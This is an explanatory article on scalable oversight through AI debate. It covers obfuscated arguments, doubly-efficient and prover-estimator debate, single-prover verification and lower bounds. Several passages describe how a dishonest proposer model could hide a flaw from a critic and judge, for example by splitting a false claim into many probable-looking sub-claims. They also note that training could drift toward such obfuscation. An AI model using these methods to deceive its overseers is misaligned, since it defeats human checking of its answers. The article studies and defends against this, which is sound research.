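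Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2026 paper describes how a dishonest proposer can exploit the difference. Suppose n is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes, and the proposer claims that n is prime. The smaller factor must be below the square root of n, so the proposer divides the numbers up to that root into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. The fast test shows the critic that one of these claims is false, but not which one, so the critic picks an interval at random. The proposer divides that interval into ten smaller ones, and the debate continues for about 300 rounds until one number is left.

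The proposer claims that this number does not divide n. The judge does the division and finds that the proposer is right, unless the critic has guessed correctly in every round, which has a chance of less than one in 10³⁰⁰. A critic that could reliably pick the false interval would end up at a factor of n, so it would have to be able to factor n. Questioning a copy of the proposer doesn't help either, because the proposer doesn't know where the factor is, so all its copies can give the same answer about every interval.

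The judge can't simply believe the critic, because the critic may be dishonest. Suppose an honest proposer says that n is not prime and supports its answer with a proof that the fast test is reliable. A dishonest critic can reply that the proof contains a mistake somewhere but that it can't say where, just as the honest critic said about the intervals. Checking a few steps probably won't help the judge tell the honest argument from the dishonest one, because every step in the first is correct and so are almost all the steps in the second.

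Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to work in practice, because the honest side might persuade the judge that a mistake in a proof about a primality test is much easier to find than a factor of n, so the critic's failure to find a mistake is stronger evidence than a failure to find a factor. They were more concerned about a general method that could hide a flaw in an argument on almost any subject.

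In its logical form, the recipe defends a false claim F by picking a statement A that, as far as either side knows, is as likely to be true as false. The debater then claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second counts as true, because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can defend each claim in the same way, using new statements. This produces four claims with one false, then eight with one false, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each with a 99.9% chance of being true.

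The debater looks for sub-claims that an honest expert might make. Each should be probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. Some of these will be false, and each false one that goes unchallenged makes the rest of the argument easier. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they studied. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In the early splits of the argument, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except to check every claim.

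### Why the simple repairs fail

One simple fix would be to let the critic win by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere. This would defeat the proposer in the prime-number debate, but it would also let a dishonest critic defeat any long, correct argument with the same claim.

Asking the critic to state its doubts as probabilities does not solve the problem. Barnes and Christiano published parts of two honest arguments about physics. Each part had around 30 claims, though less than half of each argument was written out. Among the claims that were not split further, the widest disagreement was between probabilities of almost 100% and 96%. If 30 independent claims each have a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 29%. A dishonest critic can therefore reject the conclusion while barely disputing any single claim. To side with the honest debater, the judge would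 often have to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

Penalising long arguments could hurt the honest side more. In the prime-number debate, the proposer can state the lie in one sentence, whereas the honest answer needs a proof that the test works. Honest arguments also tend to be long because the judge doesn't share the concepts and instincts that an expert has built up over years. The expert may use them to reach an answer quickly, but then has to replace each shortcut with an explanation for the judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) makes a similar point about AI systems, whose computations may be short in the form the systems use but too long to write out in a form that people could judge.

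A stricter policy of rejecting all complex arguments would make debate sound but not complete, because honest proposers would lose whenever a true claim needed a complex argument. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions require arguments that are too large to search for flaws and too fragile to survive a few mistakes. Later protocols accept some of this incompleteness, either by requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in advance or by rejecting arguments that fail if one step is wrong.

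Random spot checks would catch an argument with many flaws but would usually miss a single flaw. If one of 1,024 claims is false, a judge who checks 50 of them will miss it about 95% of the time. Checking every claim would reveal the false one, but a judge who could do that would not need a debate.

A reader of the 2020 report suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. The reply was that this was the obvious next step, but that the expert's reasons might be impossible to explain. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, and a layperson can't check that feeling. For the same reason, the judge can't require debaters to argue from their real reasons for believing something. An honest expert may have relied on intuition and need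 to construct a different argument for the judge.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has the resources to verify. For debaters limited to polynomial time, the problems that debate can settle shrink from PSPACE to MA. MA resembles NP, whose problems a judge can settle without a critic, except that the checker may use random numbers and has to be right only with high probability. On this analysis, the critic hardly increases the range of questions a judge can settle, though it may still save the judge a great deal of work.

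### How often the problem arises

Nobody has measured how often obfuscated arguments would arise in a realistic debate. In 2020 a small group was deliberately trying to break the game, which is a good way to discover a weakness but gives little evidence of how common it is. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the published examples, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The group also used obfuscated arguments in free-text debates, but dishonest debaters had so many other ways to confuse the judge there that it was hard to tell how much the obfuscation added. The honest debaters also may not have played as well as they could have. An argument that rests on several independent lines of evidence can survive a mistake in one of them.

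There is also reason to expect more trouble from AI systems than from people. The reply to the same reader noted that humans may not be naturally good at this strategy and that a model might be better. Training would reward a model for any strategy that wins, whether or not the model set out to deceive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that obfuscation emerged in the 2020 experiments without anyone designing it from theory, and they think training could well drift towards it in some settings.

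In their plan for using debate, Shah and colleagues list this problem among those that remain open. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. One step in the safety case is that a short debate gives nearly the same result as examining every branch of the full argument. The sketch identifies obfuscated arguments as the main way this step could fail, and calls for a mathematical proof that the chosen protocol avoids such failures.

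Experiments with AI models have barely addressed the question. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on a debate protocol designed to prevent obfuscation. The models had one to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and debated reading-comprehension questions about passages of several thousand words. Training had little effect. The smallest proposer hardly changed its behaviour, and its critic's judgments about the sub-claims stayed at around 60% accuracy. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the proposer's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

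Guan and Hou argue that the cause is a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn through ordinary training, and that larger models alone would not fix it. Their experiment cannot establish this, because models that struggle to break a claim into relevant parts may be too weak to learn the game. The experiment also provides no evidence about obfuscation. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow to save computing power, and they did not plant hidden flaws or measure whether any appeared. They recommend first getting models to learn the basic game reliably, then testing them on long arguments with hidden flaws, where some branches are much harder to check than others.

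## Writing the whole argument out in advance

In the prime-number debate, the proposer could hide its lie because it only had to split the one interval the critic picked. Nobody saw the roughly 10³⁰⁸ divisions the claim rested on. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a protocol in which the proposer writes out every step before the critic replies. The critic then names one step it disputes, and the judge checks only that step.

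Doubly-efficient debate takes its name from earlier work on delegated computation in which both the verifier and the honest prover have limited time. The honest debaters do little more work than it takes to carry out the task once, and the judge does far less.

### How the critic finds the flaw

The debaters start from an agreed procedure, which can be a program or a set of instructions in ordinary language. Some steps may call for human judgment, such as deciding whether a clause in a contract is ambiguous. The proposer carries out the procedure and writes down the result of each step, producing a record that theorists call a transcript.

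If the conclusion is wrong, at least one entry in the transcript doesn't follow from the earlier entries it depends on. An honest critic finds it by running the same procedure and looking for the first entry that differs from its own. The judge reads that entry and the few it depends on, then checks that single step, which takes at most one human judgment. Unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest proposer, because the critic can check whatever the proposer writes in about the time the procedure takes.

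An obfuscated argument works because the proposer can assert more than the critic has time to examine. The proposer can't do this when it has to write out the whole argument in advance. For example, a proposer that claims a 617-digit composite number is prime can't write out the about 10³⁰⁸ divisions needed to rule out every possible factor. It could write out a run of the fast primality test, but the critic can run the same test and point to the step that the proposer falsified.

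Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover the case where the proposer devises a solution and must argue that it is right, with the agreed procedure used to check that argument. The method extends to any solution that people could verify by reading the whole argument, however long that took. Barnes and Christiano reached much the same limit in 2020.

After training, the debate still runs, but no people take part, and users trust the proposer's output unless the critic points out a flaw.

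### When people disagree about a step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and plans to find the relevant studies, discard any with a clear methodological flaw and analyse the rest. Raters will disagree about whether a particular study has a clear flaw. If the proposer could write down either answer in such cases, it could always choose the one that favoured its conclusion. This is the problem with coin tosses that the 2018 paper left open.

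Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve it by making the proposer state probabilities and leaving the outcomes to chance. Each step goes as follows:

1. The proposer states the probability that the next entry is "yes", given the earlier entries. For one study, it might state a 75% probability that a rater would find a clear flaw.
2. The proposer asks a separate copy of the critic for a random number between 0 and 1, and the critic asks a separate copy of the proposer for another.
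3. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If either side chose its number at random, the result is random too.
4. If the result is 0.75 or less, the entry is "yes" and the study is discarded. Otherwise the entry is "no".
5. The critic may abort the debate, and should do so if the stated probability is too far from its own estimate.

If the critic aborts, many raters answer the question about that study. The proposer wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to 75%, and the critic wins otherwise, so the critic can't gain by stopping a debate without good reason. If the critic never aborts, the last entry in the transcript decides the debate.

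A dishonest proposer can still shift every probability by slightly less than this test would detect. The Lipschitz constant K limits the combined effect of these shifts. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most a given amount, the probability of the final conclusion changes by at most K times that amount.

For example, suppose a conclusion requires 1,000 separate judgments to all be "yes", and each has a 99.9% chance of being "yes". The chance that they all are is 37%. Raising each probability to 99.95% increases that chance to 61%, so K is more than 470. Suppose instead that the conclusion follows the majority of the 1,000 judgments, and each has a 90% chance of being "yes". The probabilities would have to fall by about 40 percentage points to reverse the conclusion, and K is below 2.5.

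The number of human answers needed for the test grows with K², because detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many answers. The protocol therefore saves human work only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. In the first example, K² is over 200,000, so asking people all 1,000 questions would take less work.

The table shows the resources needed in the main theorems, leaving out constant factors. The procedure has T steps, uses S bits of memory and includes questions of length l for people to answer.

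| Protocol | Time for proposer and critic, each | Time for judge | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, halving the dispute | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Fixed answers, full transcript | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Uncertain answers, full transcript | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The first row is the halving game from the 1,024-step example, which also avoids obfuscation if both sides can run the whole program.

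The constant factors are small when answers are fixed but very large when they are uncertain. Even with K equal to 1, the published formula requires about 20 million human answers about the disputed step. The theorem is about how this number grows, and a tighter proof could probably reduce it a lot, but the protocol as written is far from practical. It guarantees that an honest proposer with a correct answer wins at least 60% of the time and that a wrong answer wins at most 40% of the time. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict would raise the 60% to about 98%.

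### What the proposer has to write

The drawback of this protocol is that the proposer must write out the whole argument. If every claim splits into ten parts and a debate lasts six rounds, the proposer in a recursive debate states 60 sub-claims. In doubly-efficient debate, the proposer would have to state more than a million, and the critic would have to examine them all.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this to the pull request. The proposer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. In recursive debate, the debaters discussed the version of one library because the critic had questioned one function. Here the proposer would have to state the version behind every library call before the critic said anything. The judge would still read very little,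 but the two systems would do far more work, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call "a significant sacrifice".

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that some of what very capable AI systems compute, like the physics experts' intuitions, may have no transcript of feasible length that a human could check.

The theorems also assume that both debaters can predict human judgments very accurately. Suppose a transcript has 10,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the critic mispredicts the human answer on 1% of the steps. It would find about 100 correct steps that look wrong, along with the real flaw. It can dispute only one step, so it would probably lose unless it could tell which of its doubts were justified. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debaters that predict less accurately would be good enough.

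### Replacing the critic with a proof

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether oversight should depend on a critic. Debate requires two systems of equal ability, training that gives them the right incentives, and at least one side that argues for the truth. In their method, a verifier, which can be a computer program, instead questions a single proposer. The verifier must catch false claims no matter how the proposer was trained.

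Shamir's proof that one prover can be enough doesn't work here, because it turns the computation into a polynomial and relies on the polynomial's values at points that don't correspond to any real input. A person who can judge whether a clause is ambiguous still can't supply the value at a point that matches no actual clause.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can work for every computation that consults a black box. For example, a conclusion might depend on whether the number of "yes" answers among a million human judgments is even. One false answer would reverse the conclusion, so a verifier working alone would have to check every answer. A critic could point to the false one. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict their method to computations that meet one of two conditions.

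The first condition is that the computation is ε-robust, meaning its output stays the same when up to a share ε of the black box's answers are wrong. The proposer lists every question and answer, then sends a hash of the list so that it can't change the answers later. It also sends a short cryptographic proof that those answers lead to the claimed conclusion. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and puts those questions to the black box, which here means asking people.

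If ε is 1%, that is 200 questions, whether the full list has ten thousand entries or ten million. If the conclusion is false, more than 1% of the answers must be wrong, so the chance that all 200 sampled answers are right is less than 14%. Repeating the check lowers that chance further. Random spot checks fail against an obfuscated argument because a single flaw is enough to make it wrong, but a single flaw wouldn't change the result of a robust computation.

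The second condition is that the black box behaves like a low-degree polynomial. The proposer can then encode its questions and answers as polynomials, and the verifier can compare them with the black box at one random point. Two different low-degree polynomials can agree at only a few points, so this single query is enough, even if the computation isn't robust.

Both methods still require the proposer to carry out the whole computation and record every human answer it relies on. The verifier also needs a description of the computation in advance. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check tasks that people don't know how to do even in principle.

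A follow-up, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), replaces the cryptography with the developers' control over the computer on which the proposer runs. The verifier saves the proposer's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks another. Because the restored state contains no record of the other questions, the proposer can't adapt its answers to them. The guarantee holds even if the proposer has unlimited computing power, but it fails if the proposer can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind.

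Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on handwritten digits, using a classifier that guesses a digit from six pixels as the black box. Each computation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and checked whether it labeled most of them as a particular digit. The largest used about 67 million views. The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries and took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly, while the proposer took about 60 times as long as running it directly. The experiment shows that the protocol can work at this scale. However, a majority vote over many similar views is an unusually robust computation, and the black box was a small program rather than a person.

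### Whether human judgment meets the conditions

Human judgment almost certainly doesn't meet the algebraic condition. The verifier's random point usually doesn't correspond to any question a person could understand. Chen and colleagues suggest databases as a better fit, because standard methods can extend any database to a low-degree polynomial. But each new value combines all the original entries, so someone trustworthy would have to compute the new values. A model trained to predict human answers might have a suitable structure, but then the verifier would be checking the proposer against the model's predictions, including any errors.

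Robustness is more plausible. Chen and colleagues argue that because people make mistakes, a conclusion that a few wrong answers could overturn isn't very meaningful. For tasks that aren't robust, they suggest rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This works well for some tasks. If most studies of caffeine clearly point the same way, a few wrong judgments about their quality won't matter. But Chen and colleagues introduce the problem with a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct, so a single bad clause reverses the conclusion.

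Asking more people doesn't solve this. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses, one of which is bad, and 11 people judge each clause. A dishonest proposer only has to misreport six of the 11,000 answers, or about 0.05%, to make the bad clause pass. This means ε must be smaller than that, so the verifier would have to ask more than 3,600 questions. Having one person read every clause would take less work. Asking several people the same question also can't correct a mistake that most people make.

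Chen and colleagues say future experiments should test which realistic oversight tasks are robust. The pull request probably isn't robust, since a single faulty function can break a program.

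## Rejecting arguments that fail if one step is wrong

Doubly-efficient debate stops a proposer from hiding a flaw, but both systems have to work through the entire argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues return to recursive debate, where the proposer splits only the claims that the debate reaches. The critic now estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true, rather than having to find the false one. The proposer then has to point to an estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can find the flaw in an argument, the proposer can't do this reliably, and a critic with sensible estimates wins.

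The change also makes it harder for honest proposers to defend true claims, because a critic can now attack a true claim by raising a small doubt about every part of it. An honest proposer therefore needs an argument that small doubts can't overturn.

### How fragile an argument is

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a claim in social science that counts as true if most published studies support it. Suppose there are 99 studies, and the proposer says that 66 support the claim. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If the proposer says that 50 support it, one wrong study is enough.

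The number ρ measures this difference. Suppose the critic's probability for each sub-claim is off by at most some small amount. The argument is ρ-stable if the resulting probability of the conclusion is off by at most ρ times that amount.

With 66 supporting studies, ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9, so a critic that doubts each study by one percentage point can doubt the conclusion by at most 3.9 points. With 50 supporting studies, ρ is 50. The critic can claim a 50% chance that exactly one study is wrong, with each equally likely to be the wrong one. It then doubts each study by one point and the conclusion by 50 points.

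| Argument | Mistakes needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 studies support the claim | 50 | 2.0 |
| 66 of 99 studies support the claim | 17 | 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the claim | 1 | 50 |
| A chain of n steps that must all hold | 1 | n |

The first version of the prover-estimator paper, from June 2025, defined stability using conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the second study is right given that the first one is wrong. This definition made the paper's main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and they co-authored the July 2026 version, which defines stability using the overall probability of each sub-claim.

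The difference matters when errors are correlated. Suppose the critic thinks there is a 10% chance that all 99 studies used the same faulty data, and otherwise trusts them. Each study then has a 90% chance of being right, and so does the majority. If the errors were independent, 90% per study would make the majority almost certain to be right. The new definition covers this critic, whose confidence in the second study falls to zero once the first turns out to be wrong. The old definition did not, because it covered only small changes to the conditional probabilities.

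The correction changed the requirement on arguments considerably. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a less technical account of the original version, describes a stable argument as one where 90% confidence in each sub-claim should give, say, 95% confidence in the conclusion. No argument can guarantee that under the new definition, because the critic may always claim that the sub-claims would fail together. ρ is therefore never below 1, and errors can grow from the sub-claims to the conclusion. The appendix of the July version contains the corrected proof, but parts of the main text still give the old definition and bounds.

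### A debate in which the critic only estimates

At the start, the proposer answers the question and the critic states the probability p that the claim is true. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The proposer says whether p is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q sub-claims.
2. The critic states how likely each sub-claim is to be true, including how they depend on one another.
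3. A random draw based on these probabilities marks each sub-claim true or false, and the agreed rule combines the results into a verdict m on the claim, which is 1 for true and 0 for false.
4. The proposer receives a reward, and the critic loses the same amount.
5. The proposer picks one of the sub-claims. The critic's probability for it becomes the new p, and the next round begins.

After the last split, the judge decides the remaining claim directly, and m is the judge's answer. If the judge needs details of the proposer's argument to answer, a copy of the proposer that has not seen the debate must supply them. As in cross-examination, this prevents the proposer from adapting the details to how the debate has gone.

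The rounds count down from d to 1, and the judge's check is round 0. In the corrected proof, the reward in round k is

reward = ρ⁻ᵏ × g × (m − p),

where g is 1 if the proposer said that p was too low, −1 if it said too high, and 0 if it said about right.

For example, suppose the proposer claims that a function in a pull request handles refunds correctly, and the critic gives this a 20% chance. The proposer objects that this is too low and offers ten tests as evidence. Everyone has agreed to accept the claim if at least seven of the tests hold up. The critic then gives probabilities for the tests that imply a 90% chance of at least seven holding up. On average, m is 0.9, so the proposer earns 0.7 times the stake for that round. The judge does nothing, because the reward formula automatically accounts for the contradiction between the critic's estimates.

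### Why the stakes rise

A cleverer critic would avoid the contradiction by lying about the tests as well. Suppose the claim is true and all ten tests are sound. At least four tests would have to fail to overturn the claim, so ρ is 10/4, or 2.5. The critic's estimate of 20% for the claim is 80 percentage points too low. To keep its estimates for the tests consistent with that figure, the critic has to set at least one of them 80/2.5 = 32 points too low. The proposer loses nothing on average in this round and picks that test for the next round.

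If ρ is also 2.5 in the next two rounds, the critic can reduce its largest error to 12.8 points in the first of them and about 5 in the second. If the stakes stayed constant, the critic could start with a huge lie and divide it into errors so small that it would lose almost nothing at the final check. The stakes therefore grow by a factor of ρ each round. Because the critic's largest error can shrink by at most the same factor, error times stake never falls. The critic loses at least as much by admitting the truth in a later round, or by waiting for the judge, as by admitting it in the first round.

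An honest critic makes no errors for the proposer to correct, so the protocol adds a small opening reward of ρ to the power −(d + 1). The proposer receives this reward if its answer matches a random draw from the critic's opening probability. A proposer that gives the right answer to an honest critic always earns it.

The completeness theorem follows from this. If the proposer has a stable argument and can correctly answer every sub-claim in it, its expected payoff is at least ρ to the power −(d + 1), whatever the critic does and however much computing power it has. With ρ = 4, five rounds and a stake of 1 in the final check, that minimum is 1/4,096.

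The proposer also has to know the answers, because many formally stable arguments would otherwise be useless. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving pointed out that a proposer could translate almost any problem into algebra with plenty of redundant evidence, but would not know whether the individual pieces were true.

### When nobody can find the flaw

The prime-number debate is a good test because it is the standard example of what Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments. Under the old rules, the critic had to pick one of the proposer's ten intervals and almost always picked the wrong one.

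Under the new rules, the critic can run the fast primality test, conclude that the claim is false, and give each interval a 10% chance of containing the smaller factor, which is consistent with rejecting the claim. Suppose the proposer picks an interval and says that the critic's 90% estimate that it is empty is too low. The proposer then splits the interval again, and the critic gives each new part a 1% chance of containing the factor, which is also consistent. When the judge checks a single number, the critic is almost certain that it isn't a factor. In almost every debate the critic is right, and the proposer gains very little for having said that the estimate was too low. In the extremely rare debate where the number is a factor, the proposer loses heavily. These gains and losses cancel out on average.

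The critic never needed to know where the factor was. It only needed estimates that the proposer could not improve on.

The soundness theorem generalises this. For every proposer, some critic can limit the proposer's average reward to its share of correct answers times ρ to the power −(d + 1), plus a small margin η. A proposer that is always wrong therefore earns at most η. This holds even if the proposer's argument is unstable or contains sub-claims that nobody can answer, so instability makes the method less useful but not less safe. Developers could also check whether training has worked by comparing the proposer's average reward with what an honest proposer would earn.

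To prove the theorem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues build the critic by repeated correction. They start with estimates that treat all outcomes as equally likely. If the proposer can predict, on average, the direction in which the estimates are wrong, they use its predictions to adjust the estimates. Each adjustment brings the estimates closer to the truth by some minimum amount, so after a limited number of adjustments the proposer can predict the direction of the errors no better than chance. The finished critic mostly runs the proposer many times and combines the results, so its computing needs depend on the proposer's.

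However, nobody could carry out this construction, since each adjustment requires the true answers. The theorem shows that a good critic exists but not how to train one. The guaranteed size of the critic is also very large. Leaving out constant factors, the corrected proof gives it as

q × 2³𐞥 × n × d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question and the operations counted include runs of the proposer. The factor 2³𐞥 arises because the critic has to keep track of every combination of answers to the q sub-claims. With ten sub-claims it is about a billion, and with 99 studies it is about 10⁸⁹, so the theorem is only meaningful for splits into a few parts. The margin η also has to be well below the honest proposer's reward of 1/4,096. A real critic might manage with far less, but the proof does not show this. Jacob Pfau raised a similar doubt in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post,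 asking whether the small critics in the theorem might be too weak a result to matter in practice.

The critic must also have access to whatever the proposer knows. When a reader asked what happens if only the proposer knows where the flaw is, Irving replied that the analysis assumes two copies of the same model, or very similar ones, and that a much stronger proposer could make arguments the critic couldn't defend against.

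### Catching a false claim without looking for the flaw

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Its critic only has to understand how the sub-claims combine, and needs no opinion about whether any of them is true.

The protocol is based on fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the theory of how many inputs an algorithm must read to compute a result. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims where reversing all of the proposer's answers would change the conclusion. In the example with 66 supporting studies, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block.

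The critic gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more and tries to make the total as small as possible:

minimise t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

This is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem in which the goal and the constraints are all weighted sums. The smallest possible total is the fractional block sensitivity. The original definition uses a second linear program that always has the same solution value. It assigns weights to the sensitive blocks and maximises their total, while limiting the combined weight of the blocks that contain any one sub-claim to at most 1. This describes the most that a critic can doubt the conclusion while doubting each sub-claim by a limited amount, which is why fractional block sensitivity equals ρ.

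For the 66 studies, the best weights are 1/17 for each supporting study and zero for the others. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 supporting studies, so its weights add up to at least 1, and the total is 66/17. In a chain of n steps that must all hold, each step is a sensitive block by itself and must have a weight of 1, so the total is n. An irregular rule with many sub-claims can have an extremely large number of sensitive blocks, so the debaters need to use simple rules or split claims into only a few sub-claims.

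The debate uses the weights in this way:

1. The proposer splits the claim and states an answer for each sub-claim. It loses at once if these answers don't support its claim.
2. The critic solves the linear program. If the total is above the agreed limit ρ, the proposer loses.
3. The critic picks a sub-claim at random, with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total.
4. After d rounds, the judge checks the remaining claim. The proposer wins if its stated answer is right.

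To prove this, suppose the current claim is false, and consider all the sub-claims that the proposer answered wrongly. Correcting those answers would also correct the conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ, so the critic picks one of the wrong ones with probability at least 1/ρ. The debate then continues with another false claim, and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the judge is looking at a false claim with probability at least ρ to the power −d.

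With ρ = 4 and d = 5, a single run catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/1,024. About 710 runs give an even chance of catching it, about 3,070 give a 95% chance, and about 4,710 give a 99% chance. If the judge makes no mistakes, an honest proposer wins every run, so one loss is enough to reject the answer.

If every claim splits into 99 parts, five rounds lead to about 9.5 billion possible final claims. The proposer states 495 sub-claims per run, or about 1.5 million over 3,070 runs. This is a lot of work but far less than writing out the whole argument. It also compares well with the single-prover method of Chen and colleagues, whose robustness condition is closely related. If a conclusion still holds when up to 1% of its sub-claims are wrong, ρ is at most about 100. But their prover must carry out and record a computation fixed in advance, whereas here the proposer decides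 how to split each claim when the debate reaches it.

Obfuscation doesn't help a dishonest proposer, because the critic picks a step at random rather than looking for the flaw. A critic that sees the flaw can pick that step instead, since the guarantee for honest proposers holds whatever the critic does. Random sampling therefore sets a minimum chance of catching the flaw, which a capable critic can improve on.

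### How the two protocols compare

| | Prover-estimator debate | Protocol of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's task | Estimate how likely each sub-claim is | Check stability and sample by weight |
| Who picks the next sub-claim | Proposer | Critic |
| Guarantee against wrong answers | On average over many questions | On every question |
| Critic's strategy | Depends on the proposer | The same against any proposer |
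| Equilibrium | Stackelberg | Dominant strategies |

In prover-estimator debate, the critic's estimates only have to be right on average over the training questions, so a dishonest proposer may still do well on some of them. The corrected proof assumes that an honest proposer lacks the necessary knowledge on at most 1% of questions and lacks a stable argument on at most 1%. Training that comes close enough to equilibrium then produces a proposer that is wrong on fewer than 5% of questions, but nobody can say in advance which ones. The newer protocol gives every wrong answer the same minimum chance of being exposed.

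A dominant strategy is one that a player has no reason to change, whatever the other player does. Li and colleagues say that training for such strategies is much more stable than training for a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the critic's best reply changes whenever the proposer changes. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the critic several times per proposer update so the critic can keep up. Guan and Hou used about five critic updates per proposer update in the small-model experiment that produced little learning. Li and colleagues did not train any models, so the practical advantage of their protocol is still a prediction.

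Neither protocol gives a strong signal from one debate. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, a wrong answer makes the proposer lose one extra time in about a thousand runs under the newer protocol. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which accepting more fragile arguments requires more computing power to verify them.

### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of human answers needed to check an argument. If ρ is at least 4 in every split of a five-round argument, any method that is right at least 95% of the time, whatever the answers turn out to be, needs at least 922 of them. In general, the bound is (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ, where ε is the permitted error rate and d is the number of rounds. Their protocol needs about 3,070 runs for similar confidence, so it is within a small factor of the best possible.

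For example, suppose an argument is a chain of 1,000 steps and a checker asks about 100 of them, chosen by any method. At least one step must have no more than a 10% chance of being checked. If the true answer changed at that step alone, the conclusion would change too, but the checker would see the same answers at least 90% of the time. The general proof shows that there is always some set of final claims that the checker is unlikely to ask about and that would overturn the conclusion if their true answers changed.

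This holds even if the critic is honest, cooperates with the judge and can see the complete argument. The bound counts the answers that the critic and judge consult together, so a person may not have to give all 922. A critic that predicts human judgments well could run the samples itself and show the judge only a final claim that looks wrong. The total work would be the same, but the critic would do most of it.

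Splitting a fragile argument gradually doesn't help either. A chain of 1,024 steps has a ρ of 1,024 if the proposer presents all the steps at once. If the proposer halves it ten times, each split has a ρ of only 2 and would pass a strict stability check. But the ten splits multiply to 2^10 = 1,024, so finding one false step still takes about as many samples as there are steps.

The bound assumes that the final claims are all different questions, because if they were all the same question, one answer would settle them all. It also assumes that the human judge is a black box whose answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to another. Real human judgments are more regular than this. A lawyer who accepts a clause in one contract will probably accept a nearly identical clause in the next. A protocol that used such patterns could beat the bound, as the low-degree method of Chen and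 colleagues does for black boxes with a particular algebraic structure. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could read the code behind human judgment, as the classical theorems in effect require, but they think some weaker assumption might be enough. They also leave open whether a protocol could make better use of a critic that is as capable as the proposer.

### Proofs and programs

Many useful arguments, including most proofs and programs, are chains. In the discussion of the 2025 version, Beth Barnes, who had led the 2020 experiments, objected that the stability requirement excludes every argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs. She thought the word "avoiding" in the paper's title was somewhat misleading, since the protocol did not solve her original examples. She thought the hard part had always been accepting honest arguments that look obfuscated, not rejecting dishonest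 ones. Irving agreed with her broader assessment that the paper should not greatly change people's views on whether obfuscation is a problem. The July 2026 version keeps the title, but its abstract says the protocol mitigates the problem.

The corrected definition no longer excludes chains, but a chain of n steps requires about n samples, so debate takes no less work than checking each step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that one should distrust a fragile argument if its steps rest on imprecise human judgments. Similarly, scientists who combine the results of many studies often leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. This test gives good reason to reject a conclusion that depends on 50 of 99 studies, or one that fails if any one of 1,000 slightly unreliable judgments is wrong.

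The reply is weaker when the steps are exact. Whether a function returns the right value on a given input usually has a definite answer, and a long chain of such steps can still be reliable. With the prover-estimator theorem, for example, a single faulty definition invalidated the 2025 result, and the response was to repair the proof, not to distrust long proofs. When every step is exact, though, a program can often check all of them, as proof assistants do for mathematics written in a formal language. The difficult cases, which include most pull requests, are chains of mostly exact steps that also depend on what the client wanted or how the documentation should be read.

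Their other reply is that a proposer can often add evidence. They suggest that in code review, the proposer should supply enough tests that the code probably works even if the critic doubts any single test. They also prove that if enough independent pieces of evidence support every human judgment in an argument, the proposer can replace each judgment with a majority vote and get a stable argument. The method goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. However, the theorem is one of the parts of the paper that still use the old definition.

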